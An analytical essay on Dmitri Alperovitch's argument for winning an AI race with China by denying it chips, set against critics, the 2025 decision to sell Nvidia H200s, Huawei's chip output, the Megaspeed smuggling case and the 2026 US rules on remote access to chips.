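# Dmitri Alperovitch's argument for winning an AI race with China, and his critics

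## Alperovitch's case that the United States must win

Dmitri Alperovitch is an American cybersecurity executive and foreign-policy writer. He argues that the United States is in a second Cold War, this time with China, and that artificial intelligence (AI) is the contest most likely to decide it. He argues that the way to win is to keep China short of the computing power AI needs. Many people in Washington hold some version of this view. Describing AI development as a contest between countries that one of them can win is called race framing. Most of its critics attack the framing in general and never mention Alperovitch.

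Alperovitch grew up in the Soviet Union and, according to Lawfare, emigrated from Russia in 1994 at age 13. In January 2010 he was working for a cybersecurity company when Google asked the company for help with a break-in. He described what followed in *Confronting the China Challenge, With Dmitri Alperovitch*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview recorded in April 2025. The investigation, which he named Operation Aurora, traced the break-in to the Chinese government, which was stealing trade secrets from companies across the American economy and reading Tibetan activists' email. At a White House briefing in 2011, an official told him not to worry, because a country that keeps stealing cannot innovate. Alperovitch thought this was condescending and historically wrong, since Soviet spies stole the secrets of the atomic bomb and Soviet physicists then designed a hydrogen bomb on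 their own. He co-founded the security firm CrowdStrike and now chairs Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank.

Alperovitch's argument depends on hardware. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes from specialized processors called AI chips. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones, including the H100 and H200 and the next generation, the Blackwell series. Export controls are rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a license for it. In October 2022 the Biden administration used them to restrict sales of advanced AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia then modified the H100 to fall just under the limit and sold it to China as the H800. Washington banned that chip too a year later, but Alperovitch says that Chinese firms had already bought a great many by then, and that the Chinese lab DeepSeek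 trained its famous model on them.

The controls on equipment also have a gap, because China can still import older lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The first Trump administration had kept the Dutch firm ASML from selling China only its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how the controls have since spread beyond hardware to remote access, meaning the renting of computing power in a data center abroad, and in 2026 to some of the most advanced models of the American lab Anthropic. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the terms for chip sales to third-party data centers abroad and added license requirements for five more countries, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). But President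 Trump had also loosened the controls in December 2025, when he decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200.

Two measures recur in arguments about whether any of this works. The compute gap is the AI computing power available to the United States divided by that available to China. The model gap is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

### The second Cold War

Alperovitch made his larger case in *World on the Brink* (2024), written with the journalist Garrett Graff. He began the book thinking the rivalry with China was quite different from the one with the Soviet Union, but came to think the two were almost identical. Both sides are building up their forces, looking for military bases, spying on each other and trying to reach the Moon first. China has about 600 nuclear warheads, double its total a decade earlier. He thinks the conflict had begun by 2014 and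 could be traced to the 1980s.

Alperovitch argues that Taiwan plays the part West Berlin played in the first Cold War, partly because of its geography. The island sits in the middle of a chain from Japan to the Philippines that hems in the Chinese navy. The water on the Chinese side of Taiwan is about 300 feet deep, too shallow to hide a submarine, while on the far side it drops to 12,000 feet. Taiwan also matters because, by Alperovitch's figures, it makes more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chips and 40 percent of all chips. He expects the danger of an invasion to peak between 2028 and 2032, and his book opens, according to Kirkus Reviews, with an imagined Chinese conquest in 2028.

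*How to Deter a Dragon*, a review in The Bulwark, accepts nearly all of this diagnosis but objects to Alperovitch's strategy. He wants the United States to reduce its commitments in Europe and the Middle East so that it can concentrate on China. The review answers that American retreat from those regions helped bring on the wars now under way there, and that a Russian victory in Ukraine would have invited an attack on Taiwan. It says of the book that "what is original is not sound and what is sound is not original." But its disagreement is about American commitments outside Asia, and it does not challenge his claim about China.

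Peter Harris, a political scientist at Colorado State University, makes a deeper criticism in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. He points out that Alperovitch tells Americans to avoid distractions but then asks them to win the peace, the economic competition, the technological race and the allies. That list seems to leave out little, so it is hard to see how the country would avoid overextension. Harris also thinks the book passes over scholars who warn against inflating Taiwan's importance. And he asks how Cold War II would end, given that the first one ended only when the Soviet Union disappeared.

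Alperovitch does not appear to have replied publicly to Harris, but the host of the Council on Foreign Relations interview asked him the same question. He does not expect China to collapse, and he thinks a nationalist government in Beijing would pose the same problems as a communist one. In his view, the aim is to confine China behind the island chain, stop it from becoming richer and more powerful than the United States, and avoid a war. "The end state is really a continued fight," he said. This candid answer fits poorly with talk of a race, which has a winner. A year later, Alperovitch gave Congress a reason to think this contest might have one too.

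### The argument before Congress

On April 16, 2026 he testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The argument of the *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will transform every industry, battlefield and government, so the country with the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the century.
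2. Compute is the binding constraint. Both countries have talented researchers and money, and large models trained on general data regularly beat smaller ones trained on specialized data.
3. At some point AI will begin to speed up its own improvement in a meaningful way. The country that crosses this threshold first will have a compounding advantage that may never close.
4. The United States holds a chokepoint in the supply of chips, and export controls have so far prevented China from closing the compute gap.
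5. The United States should therefore deny China both the chips and the means to make them.

The urgency of the argument depends on the third premise. Without it, a lead in AI is worth about as much as a lead in any other important industry, and a government might reasonably trade some of that lead for revenue or a diplomatic concession.

The second has good support from the Chinese side. Alperovitch quotes DeepSeek's founder, who said the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* cites a Tencent cloud executive who in May 2025 called the shortage of chips and computing resources the most severe problem. But the claim that cash is no constraint looks too strong. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another witness at the same hearing, notes in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that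 Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent some $80 billion in 2025 and the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. On those budgets, Chinese firms could not buy as many chips as their American rivals even if every control were lifted.

Chan also disputes the first premise, without mentioning Alperovitch. He calls the rivalry "not a single contest" and describes simultaneous contests over the efficiency of models, how widely people adopt them, and robots and other machines that put AI into the physical world. Chinese labs have done well at adoption by releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In his view, the winner is whoever turns AI into broad economic gains, and having the best model is only part of that. Chan supports export controls but considers them a partial tool that slows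 China now and pushes it to build its own chips later.

Alperovitch's recommendations follow from the conclusion:

- Washington should grant no licenses for advanced AI chips to China, and should punish violations with civil penalties, which need less proof than criminal charges.
- It should stop the sale of chipmaking equipment to China, including DUV lithography machines, and get its allies to do the same.
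- Chip designers should add a way to check where a chip is after its sale, as an aid to investigators and with no power to switch the chip off.
- The FBI should work with American labs against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which Chinese groups carry out through fake accounts that send millions of queries.
- Cloud companies should have to verify who their customers are, so that Chinese firms cannot train models on chips outside China.
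- The United States should use tariffs and monitoring to keep China from dominating the market for older, simpler chips, which Beijing could cut off in retaliation.

Much of this depends on other countries, which supply most of China's imported chipmaking equipment. China imported $10.7 billion worth in 2016 and a record $51.1 billion in 2025, while the American share fell from 23 percent to 9 percent. American sales still rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion, but other countries' sales rose from about $8 billion to more than $46 billion. A ban on American sales alone would cover less than a tenth of these imports. Alperovitch knows this and wants Washington to be ready to use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. If persuasion failed, that would mean coercing the Netherlands and Japan, which is awkward for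 a strategy that also relies on closer alliances.

Alperovitch's position on chips also fits awkwardly with his earlier one. In 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that China should remain dependent on the United States for AI and semiconductors, so that Washington could threaten to cut it off if it invaded Taiwan. By 2026 he wanted to cut China off from advanced chips immediately, but a threat to withhold chips loses its force once they are already withheld. He could reply that less advanced products leave enough leverage, or that a permanent lead in AI is worth more than a threat, though the second reply depends on premise three.

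### Whether the race has a finish line

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the strong form of the argument. Once AI systems do all the research, the pace of progress depends only on how good those systems are. Whoever has the better system improves it faster, so any gap can only grow, and even a small early lead becomes insurmountable. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports, without endorsing it, a version held by military planners, in which the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, founds a hundred-year dynasty.

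Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, thinks that this story is false and leads to bad policy. He was addressing Washington's outlook in general in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The interviewer, James Lindsay, compared AI to electricity, which changed every society without anybody winning "the electricity race." Graylin agreed that the question matters, but doubted that there is a finish line, because intelligence does not supply knowledge of the world. A mind with an enormous IQ, locked in a room with nothing to watch but game shows, would understand very little, and gaining new knowledge requires experiments, which take time. The lead on AI benchmarks also changes hands every week or two. He says China mostly wants good-enough AI in as many of its industries as possible, so the two countries are not racing toward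 the same goal.

The locked-room argument is strong for medicine or weapons but weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The best result was about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People still choose goals better than Claude does, and full recursive self-improvement has not happened. Anthropic thinks the most likely near future is one in which AI does most of the work and people set the direction. It also warns that when one step speeds up, the next slow step limits progress, as human code review already does at the company. Even a lab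 that ran at the speed of its chips would not immediately change how factories or markets work. So the acceleration inside the lab looks real, but the delays Graylin describes still apply to most things outside it.

Acceleration alone does not produce an uncatchable lead, though. Suppose that AI capability doubles every six months in both countries and that China starts six months behind, at half the American level. Ten years later, China is still six months behind and at half the American level. The leader pulls away only if it grows faster than the follower, and more compute could make that happen. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, the pace depends on the availability of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods. A country with several times the chips would then run more research and improve faster. This is the best way to read Alperovitch, because premises two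 and three then support each other.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models when such a lead fades and when it compounds. The leader and follower in his model differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests. But feedback tends to widen the gaps, because wider use improves the technology, better technology encourages wider use, and the income pays for more hardware.

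In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful. The quality gap and the use gap change on their own at rates λx and λz, which are both negative when the gaps shrink, and β and ρ are the two feedbacks between the gaps. The lead grows whenever β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. If both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, λx × λz is 0.04, so two feedbacks of just over 0.2 each are enough to make the lead grow, even without self-improving AI. If the quality gap reinforces itself (λx above zero), the lead also compounds that way, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion.

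Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in only about 20 percent of them. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader was a hundred times richer after 20 years. These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities, and they support Alperovitch's premise less than they seem to. The ranges include many scenarios with an intelligence explosion built in, and about 96 percent of the hundredfold leads came from those scenarios. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and that nobody loses control of it.

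In a result directly relevant to export controls, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 made the extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. In this model, a longer head start makes a compounding lead larger but does little to make a fading lead compound.

Alperovitch's argument holds only if AI research keeps accelerating without hitting another bottleneck and the follower cannot copy faster than the leader advances. The second condition is currently doubtful. If Chinese labs can train on the outputs of American models, each American advance helps them too, which makes his recommendation on distillation much more important than its place on his list suggests. Graylin's argument depends on copying staying easy, progress in the physical world staying slow, and compute mattering less than he says Washington believes. He argues that better algorithms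 now bring larger gains than more chips. That may be true, but American labs can also use better algorithms, including the many that Chinese labs publish, and they have more chips to run them on.

Informed people disagree about whether self-improving AI would give one country a decisive lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds (December 2, 2026), puts Anthropic and many China hawks among those who think it would. Jensen Huang, until recently the head of Nvidia, is among those who see self-improvement as one more step in the ordinary development of AI. Anthropic further concludes that a lead over China would let the United States slow down. Alperovitch, who says he is no "AI doomer," wants the lead for economic and military power. He told Congress only that the gap "may" never close. A modest chance of a permanent lead could justify denial if denial had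 few drawbacks. If it also hurries China toward making its own chips, as Chan expects, the chance has to be much higher.

### Rockets for the Soviets

Alperovitch compared selling advanced AI chips to China to selling rockets to Moscow at the height of the race to the Moon. He told the committee that in 1962 nobody would have seriously considered letting the Soviets have even America's second-best rockets for the sake of business. He had earlier used the example of supercomputers in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded in December 2025, saying that nobody considered selling them in the 1970s and that there was no debate.

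This is wrong about computers. Time described an important, largely behind-the-scenes debate in Washington over selling late-model computers to the Soviet Union. A 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, includes a table of Western and American computer sales to the Soviets from 1972 to 1977. A presidential directive, now in the CIA's public reading room, ordered simpler licensing for computer exports to Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly complained in *Exporting U.S. Technology* that in 1972 Washington had even licensed machines for grinding the tiny ball bearings that missile guidance needs. According to 19FortyFive, advocates of tighter controls prevailed only when relations soured after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

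The same record supports his policy better than his history. When the Soviets tried to buy the Cyber 76, an advanced $13 million computer, supposedly for weather forecasting, the administration blocked the sale because such machines were essential to modern weapons. Alperovitch has the same worry about chips, and he adds that Chinese law can compel any company to help the military, so selling to a civilian buyer offers little protection. He is also right that smuggling was no reason to give up on export controls. As a boy he played on a Soviet copy of an IBM personal computer, and he remembers that the copies were scarce and worse than the original, "and that's what we want China to be."

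The Cold War comparison fits China poorly. According to Chan, domestic chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. The American and Chinese economies are also tied together in a way the American and Soviet economies never were, and Alperovitch himself rules out a general separation, citing about $600 billion in trade. His story about the hydrogen bomb also weakens his case here. He tells it to show that a thief can learn to innovate, but it equally shows that a determined rival can succeed after it loses access to stolen secrets.

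The race to the Moon did have a finish line, which the United States crossed in 1969, but the Cold War went on for another twenty years. The landing did not make the next victory any easier to win. AI would be different only if premise three is true, and the comparison with rockets provides no evidence that it is.

The commercial side of the 1970s may be the closer parallel. Control Data, which made the Cyber 76, badly wanted the sale. Its chief executive, Norris, wrote to the Pentagon to complain that "inconsistent" reviews of export applications were turning the military and private industry into adversaries (Phenomenal World, 2021). Control Data did not get its license, whereas Nvidia got the president's approval for the H200 after months of lobbying by Huang.

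## The decision to sell H200 chips to China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced on Truth Social that he had told Chinese leader Xi Jinping that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. "We will protect National Security, create American Jobs, and keep America's lead in AI," he wrote. The commentator Gordon Chang, in *Trump Hands 21st Century To China*, found it hard to see how the first and third promises could both be true. The H200, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, is far better than the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia could already sell in China. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's and nine times the limit in the export rules.

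In return, the US Treasury would get 25 percent of the sales. The Wall Street Journal's editorial *Trump Says Chips Ahoy to Xi Jinping* (2025) called this a worse bargain than the sale of Manhattan. To collect the money, Washington had Nvidia bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States, charged a 25 percent tariff on them and then let them go on to China. In January 2026 the administration eased its licensing policy so that officials could review each application individually, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

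For most of 2026 Beijing held up the sales more than Washington did. By May the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in mid-July as still negligible. That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and should favor Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had an American license for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach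 China*, in practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

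The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile estimate. Chinese firms also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card for about $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 each. An H200 surely costs more than that, so $2.4 billion would buy at most about 200,000. Unless that estimate is too high, most of the stockpile must have come from somewhere other than that quarter's sales.

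As of December 2026, Washington's licensing policy still appears to permit the sales, Beijing has not approved large imports, and Nvidia has no plans to ship.

### The case for selling

In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His side's best-known argument is that developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, so sales keep China dependent on American technology. Ron Wright, co-founder of an AI industry association, argues more broadly in Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that once developers build tools around a technology and governments buy it, rivals find it difficult to displace. He would still restrict the most sensitive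 technology, but supports selling other advanced chips to vetted buyers.

According to a commentary in Just Security, Nvidia and its competitor AMD stand to lose billions in Chinese sales, which would otherwise pay for the research that keeps the United States ahead.

The advocates also argue that bans defeat their own purpose. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting China off from American chips pushes it to develop its own. The main beneficiary is Huawei, the Chinese telecom company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips. An op-ed in DC Journal says the bans gave Huawei a captive market, and one in The Fulcrum predicts that H200 sales will weaken China's state-backed chipmaking. Nvidia went further, claiming in a social media post reported by Tom's Hardware that the controls on the H20 "didn't slow China." That claim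 is hard to reconcile with the argument about dependence, because if China lost access to the H20 without slowing down, it cannot have depended on the chip very much.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants a new market as its largest American customers design their own chips. According to The Washington Times, some American AI companies that fear Chinese competition are lobbying hard against the sales.

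### Alperovitch's reply

Alperovitch called the decision "a disaster" on ChinaTalk soon after the announcement. He rejected the idea that China would become addicted to the chips, saying "Chips aren't cocaine." Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips, and nearly every leading lab uses several kinds. In a December 21 letter to the Wall Street Journal, which Chang quotes, Alperovitch predicted that China would buy Nvidia's chips while it could and use them to train competing models. He expected China to keep investing in Huawei and drop Nvidia as soon as Huawei's chips were good enough.

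He also thinks Huang's argument about bans contradicts how Nvidia runs its own business. If withholding technology only makes rivals innovate, Nvidia should give its proprietary software to AMD, but it doesn't.

He also argues that Chinese intelligence agencies can commandeer chips that a private company has installed in China, whereas they cannot put classified data on a rented server in Malaysia. He objects too that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American buyers. He supported the GAIN Act, a bill to give American customers priority, and blamed Huang for its defeat. The H200 also contains high-bandwidth memory, which Washington bans from export to China as a separate item, so he feared that ban would be weakened as well.

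Alperovitch said he could have understood trading the chips for something, such as rare earths, but that the United States was "getting nothing." That may be too harsh. Sam Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, also opposes the sales, but he attributes the softer American line to China's export controls on rare earths. If he is right, Washington was trying to ease tensions with China, although it is hard to say how far it succeeded.

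### How hard it is to leave CUDA

CUDA is the software platform programmers use to run many calculations in parallel on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has refined it for nearly two decades, and it comes with large libraries of ready-made code. A lab that switches to another platform has to rewrite its programs and then get them to run as fast as before. Alperovitch calls this "trivial." He says companies have done it in months and that an AI model can translate one set of commands into another. His point about AI translation has probably become stronger since, because Anthropic's models are now much better at speeding up training code.

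CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) agrees with Alperovitch that chip sales won't keep China dependent, but gives more weight to the difficulty of leaving CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. It accepts that CUDA gives engineers a strong reason to stay and steers some investment toward American technology. It compares a chip to a generator, whose maker can't control what the owner powers with it or when the owner replaces it, whereas a power company keeps control of the supply. Anthropic began on Nvidia's chips and has since moved most of its computing to chips from Amazon and Google, and Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. If American labs could do this without political pressure, Chinese labs with Beijing's backing probably can too.

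These examples show that a lab can leave, but they are a poor guide to how hard it would be for a Chinese lab. Anthropic moved to chips from two of the richest companies in the world, while a Chinese lab would be moving to Huawei's. DeepSeek had to delay the release of a model it tried to train on Chinese chips, according to a commentary in the Washington Examiner, which blames unstable chips, slow connections between them and inferior software. By June 2026, however, another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had released a model trained on domestic chips.

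"Trivial" therefore looks like the wrong word, and "addicted" looks like a worse one. Much of DeepSeek's trouble came from the hardware, which rewriting code would not fix. Chinese labs stay with Nvidia largely because its chips are better and Huawei cannot make enough. That dependence is real, and eight months earlier Alperovitch himself had wanted to preserve it as leverage over China on Taiwan. It will last until Huawei can supply enough good chips, whatever software Chinese engineers learn in the meantime.

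### What Huawei can make

Huawei's output is growing quickly from a low base. The Commerce Department estimated its 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while a Bloomberg report implied about 300,000. Bresnick cites 750,000 of the newest chips for 2026. He adds that their combined computing capacity is less than 1 percent of what Huawei's American competitors produce.

The gap is so wide because Chinese chips are also weaker. DeepSeek researchers concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, which is similar to the H200 but has slower memory. (The Fulcrum's op-ed gives the H200 six times the power of the best AI chip available in China, but that is roughly the H200's advantage over the H20.) In ChinaTalk's 2025 *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who helped design the American controls, compared the two companies'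 total computing power, which is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each. Huawei's published plans showed nothing better than the 910C until the end of 2027. Nvidia's best chip that year should be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. If Nvidia makes 7 to 8 million chips in 2027, Huawei would need about 200 million to match it. On generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, that would take 11 million silicon wafers, about two thirds of what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces in a year for all its customers.

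An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) argues against comparing single chips, because China can link many weaker chips into large clusters, write more efficient software and save on energy and engineering. It says Huawei's newest clusters outperform any Nvidia system. But better software helps both countries, and McGuire's estimate already allows for the clusters, since he assumes that China can link its chips without losing any computing power. China is limited by how many clusters it can fill with chips.

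According to McGuire, Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world in 2019, and TSMC made it. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and its next one was substantially worse. McGuire told The Wire China that Nvidia owes its lead over Huawei largely to the controls on chipmaking equipment. This history is good evidence for denying China the means to make chips, as Alperovitch recommends, but weaker evidence for refusing to sell it finished chips.

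Finished chips still matter because Huawei makes so few. If its newest chips perform about as well as the 910C, its 2026 output of 750,000 chips would have the computing power of about 450,000 H100s. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would add more computing power than that.

### Whether sales slow China's own chips

Beijing's refusal to let H200 chips in is the best available test of the self-reliance argument. Chinese companies clearly want them. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Beijing apparently agrees with American advocates of the sales that selling large numbers would take customers away from Huawei, since it is holding back chips that its own companies are short of. But the strategy has failed so far because Washington cannot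 make Beijing accept the sales it permits.

China did not relax its industrial policy after December 2025 either. By June 2026, Bresnick writes, Beijing had told data center operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools from Chinese suppliers. The government had identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade earlier, well before the first American controls on AI chips, and it still spends tens of billions of dollars on the industry. Bresnick expects this support to continue under either American policy, because Beijing knows that Washington could cut off the supply again at any time. Alperovitch made a similar point in December, saying that Trump could reverse any decision the next day.

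The advocates' argument is stronger for the years after 2022, when Nvidia lost much of the Chinese market to domestic chips. The bans must have contributed to that, and China might have moved more slowly if Washington had never imposed them. But in December 2025 Washington was deciding whether to lift an existing ban, and lifting it did not restore the old market.

Alperovitch's forecast has not been very accurate so far. He said that computing power, the one thing China was missing, would now flow in, and that permission to sell Blackwell chips would probably follow. A year later, fairly small numbers of H200s have reached the mainland and Blackwell is still under export controls. In the same interview, he said Beijing would restrict imports to protect Huawei, but he seems to have underestimated how much. His policy would at least not depend on Beijing continuing to limit imports, which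 it could stop doing whenever China's shortage becomes bad enough.

### Revenue, scarcity and the military

The argument about research money and Alperovitch's argument about scarcity cannot both be right. Sales to China take chips from American customers only if those customers would buy every chip Nvidia can make, and in that case Nvidia could replace the lost Chinese sales at home with little loss to its research budget. In December 2025 the evidence favored Alperovitch. Federal agencies had told him that they could not get enough chips, and Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business supported the GAIN Act even though both depend on Nvidia for supplies. American buyers may prefer newer chips to the H200, but Nvidia has to find manufacturing capacity for both. The chips stuck in Hong Kong are a bad result on either view, since nobody is using them.

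Huang has repeatedly said that China's armed forces are not interested in Nvidia's products. Bresnick describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents that contradicts this claim. In the documents, the military requests drone swarms, systems that help commanders make decisions, and chips to run them, often American designs. DeepSeek's models also appear repeatedly, so chips can help the military even if they stay in a civilian lab.

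Bresnick found no sign that American companies supply the Chinese military directly, and he notes that some of the military's projects, especially in image recognition, do not need advanced chips. His evidence does not cover the H200s sold under license in 2026. He still supports strict controls as a delaying tactic to give the Pentagon time, but he warns that smuggling will continue.

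## Leaked chips and how much time controls buy

The researcher Erich Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licenses by November 2026. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had bought more than three times as many Nvidia chips and rented chips to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it also sent some into China. Licensed sales were therefore a small part of the supply, and a policy of denying China chips depends more on stopping the rest.

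### How Megaspeed got its chips

Drawing mostly on press investigations, Grunewald and McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describe how the company worked:

1. In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked sales of advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever in the world they wanted to use them.
2. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company that belonged to one of its executives to a newly formed company in Singapore. Within four days Nvidia had certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.
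3. The Chinese internet company Alibaba signed up as its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars. Alibaba reportedly lent it money too, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral.
4. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion. The sellers needed no license, because on paper the buyer was Singaporean.
5. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers, where Alibaba and other Chinese companies used them over the internet.

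The last step, remote access, was generally legal at the time, as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. It is less clear whether Megaspeed met that condition. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they met two employees and heard that most of the directors worked from China.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept reselling chips to it. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, which had earlier been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist. Companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a license because the export rules do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

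The evidence for smuggling is weaker. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Huang said it had counted every one. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry, which may be more reliable than Nvidia's audit because Nvidia sold the chips.

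Megaspeed is one of several cases. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm in that case reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

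Huang said in 2025 that he saw no evidence of diversion. Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive on November 23, 2026, and ten days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably learned around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China. He would not say how many had gone to Megaspeed. Without that number, nobody can tell how much computing power the controls failed to keep from China.

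### Washington's response

The rule of November 16 deals mainly with rented computing power. Rhodium Group says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although the Commerce Department issued it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced AI chips to any data center that the exporter knows will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already have such customers must get a license within 90 days of November 19, or by February 17, 2027. A separate requirement covers all advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

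Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the clusters that train leading models contain. The limit also applies to data centers linked to work together, so a Chinese lab could not easily get around it by renting 700 chips at each of a hundred connected sites. The lab could still run finished models at small, unconnected sites.

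The rule has other gaps. Officials will judge applications case by case, so they could still allow renting. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies, and it may be hard to check from outside what a rented chip is doing. Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

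On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Sellers now need a license to sell these companies anything the export rules cover, and officials will deny applications by default. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny points out in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

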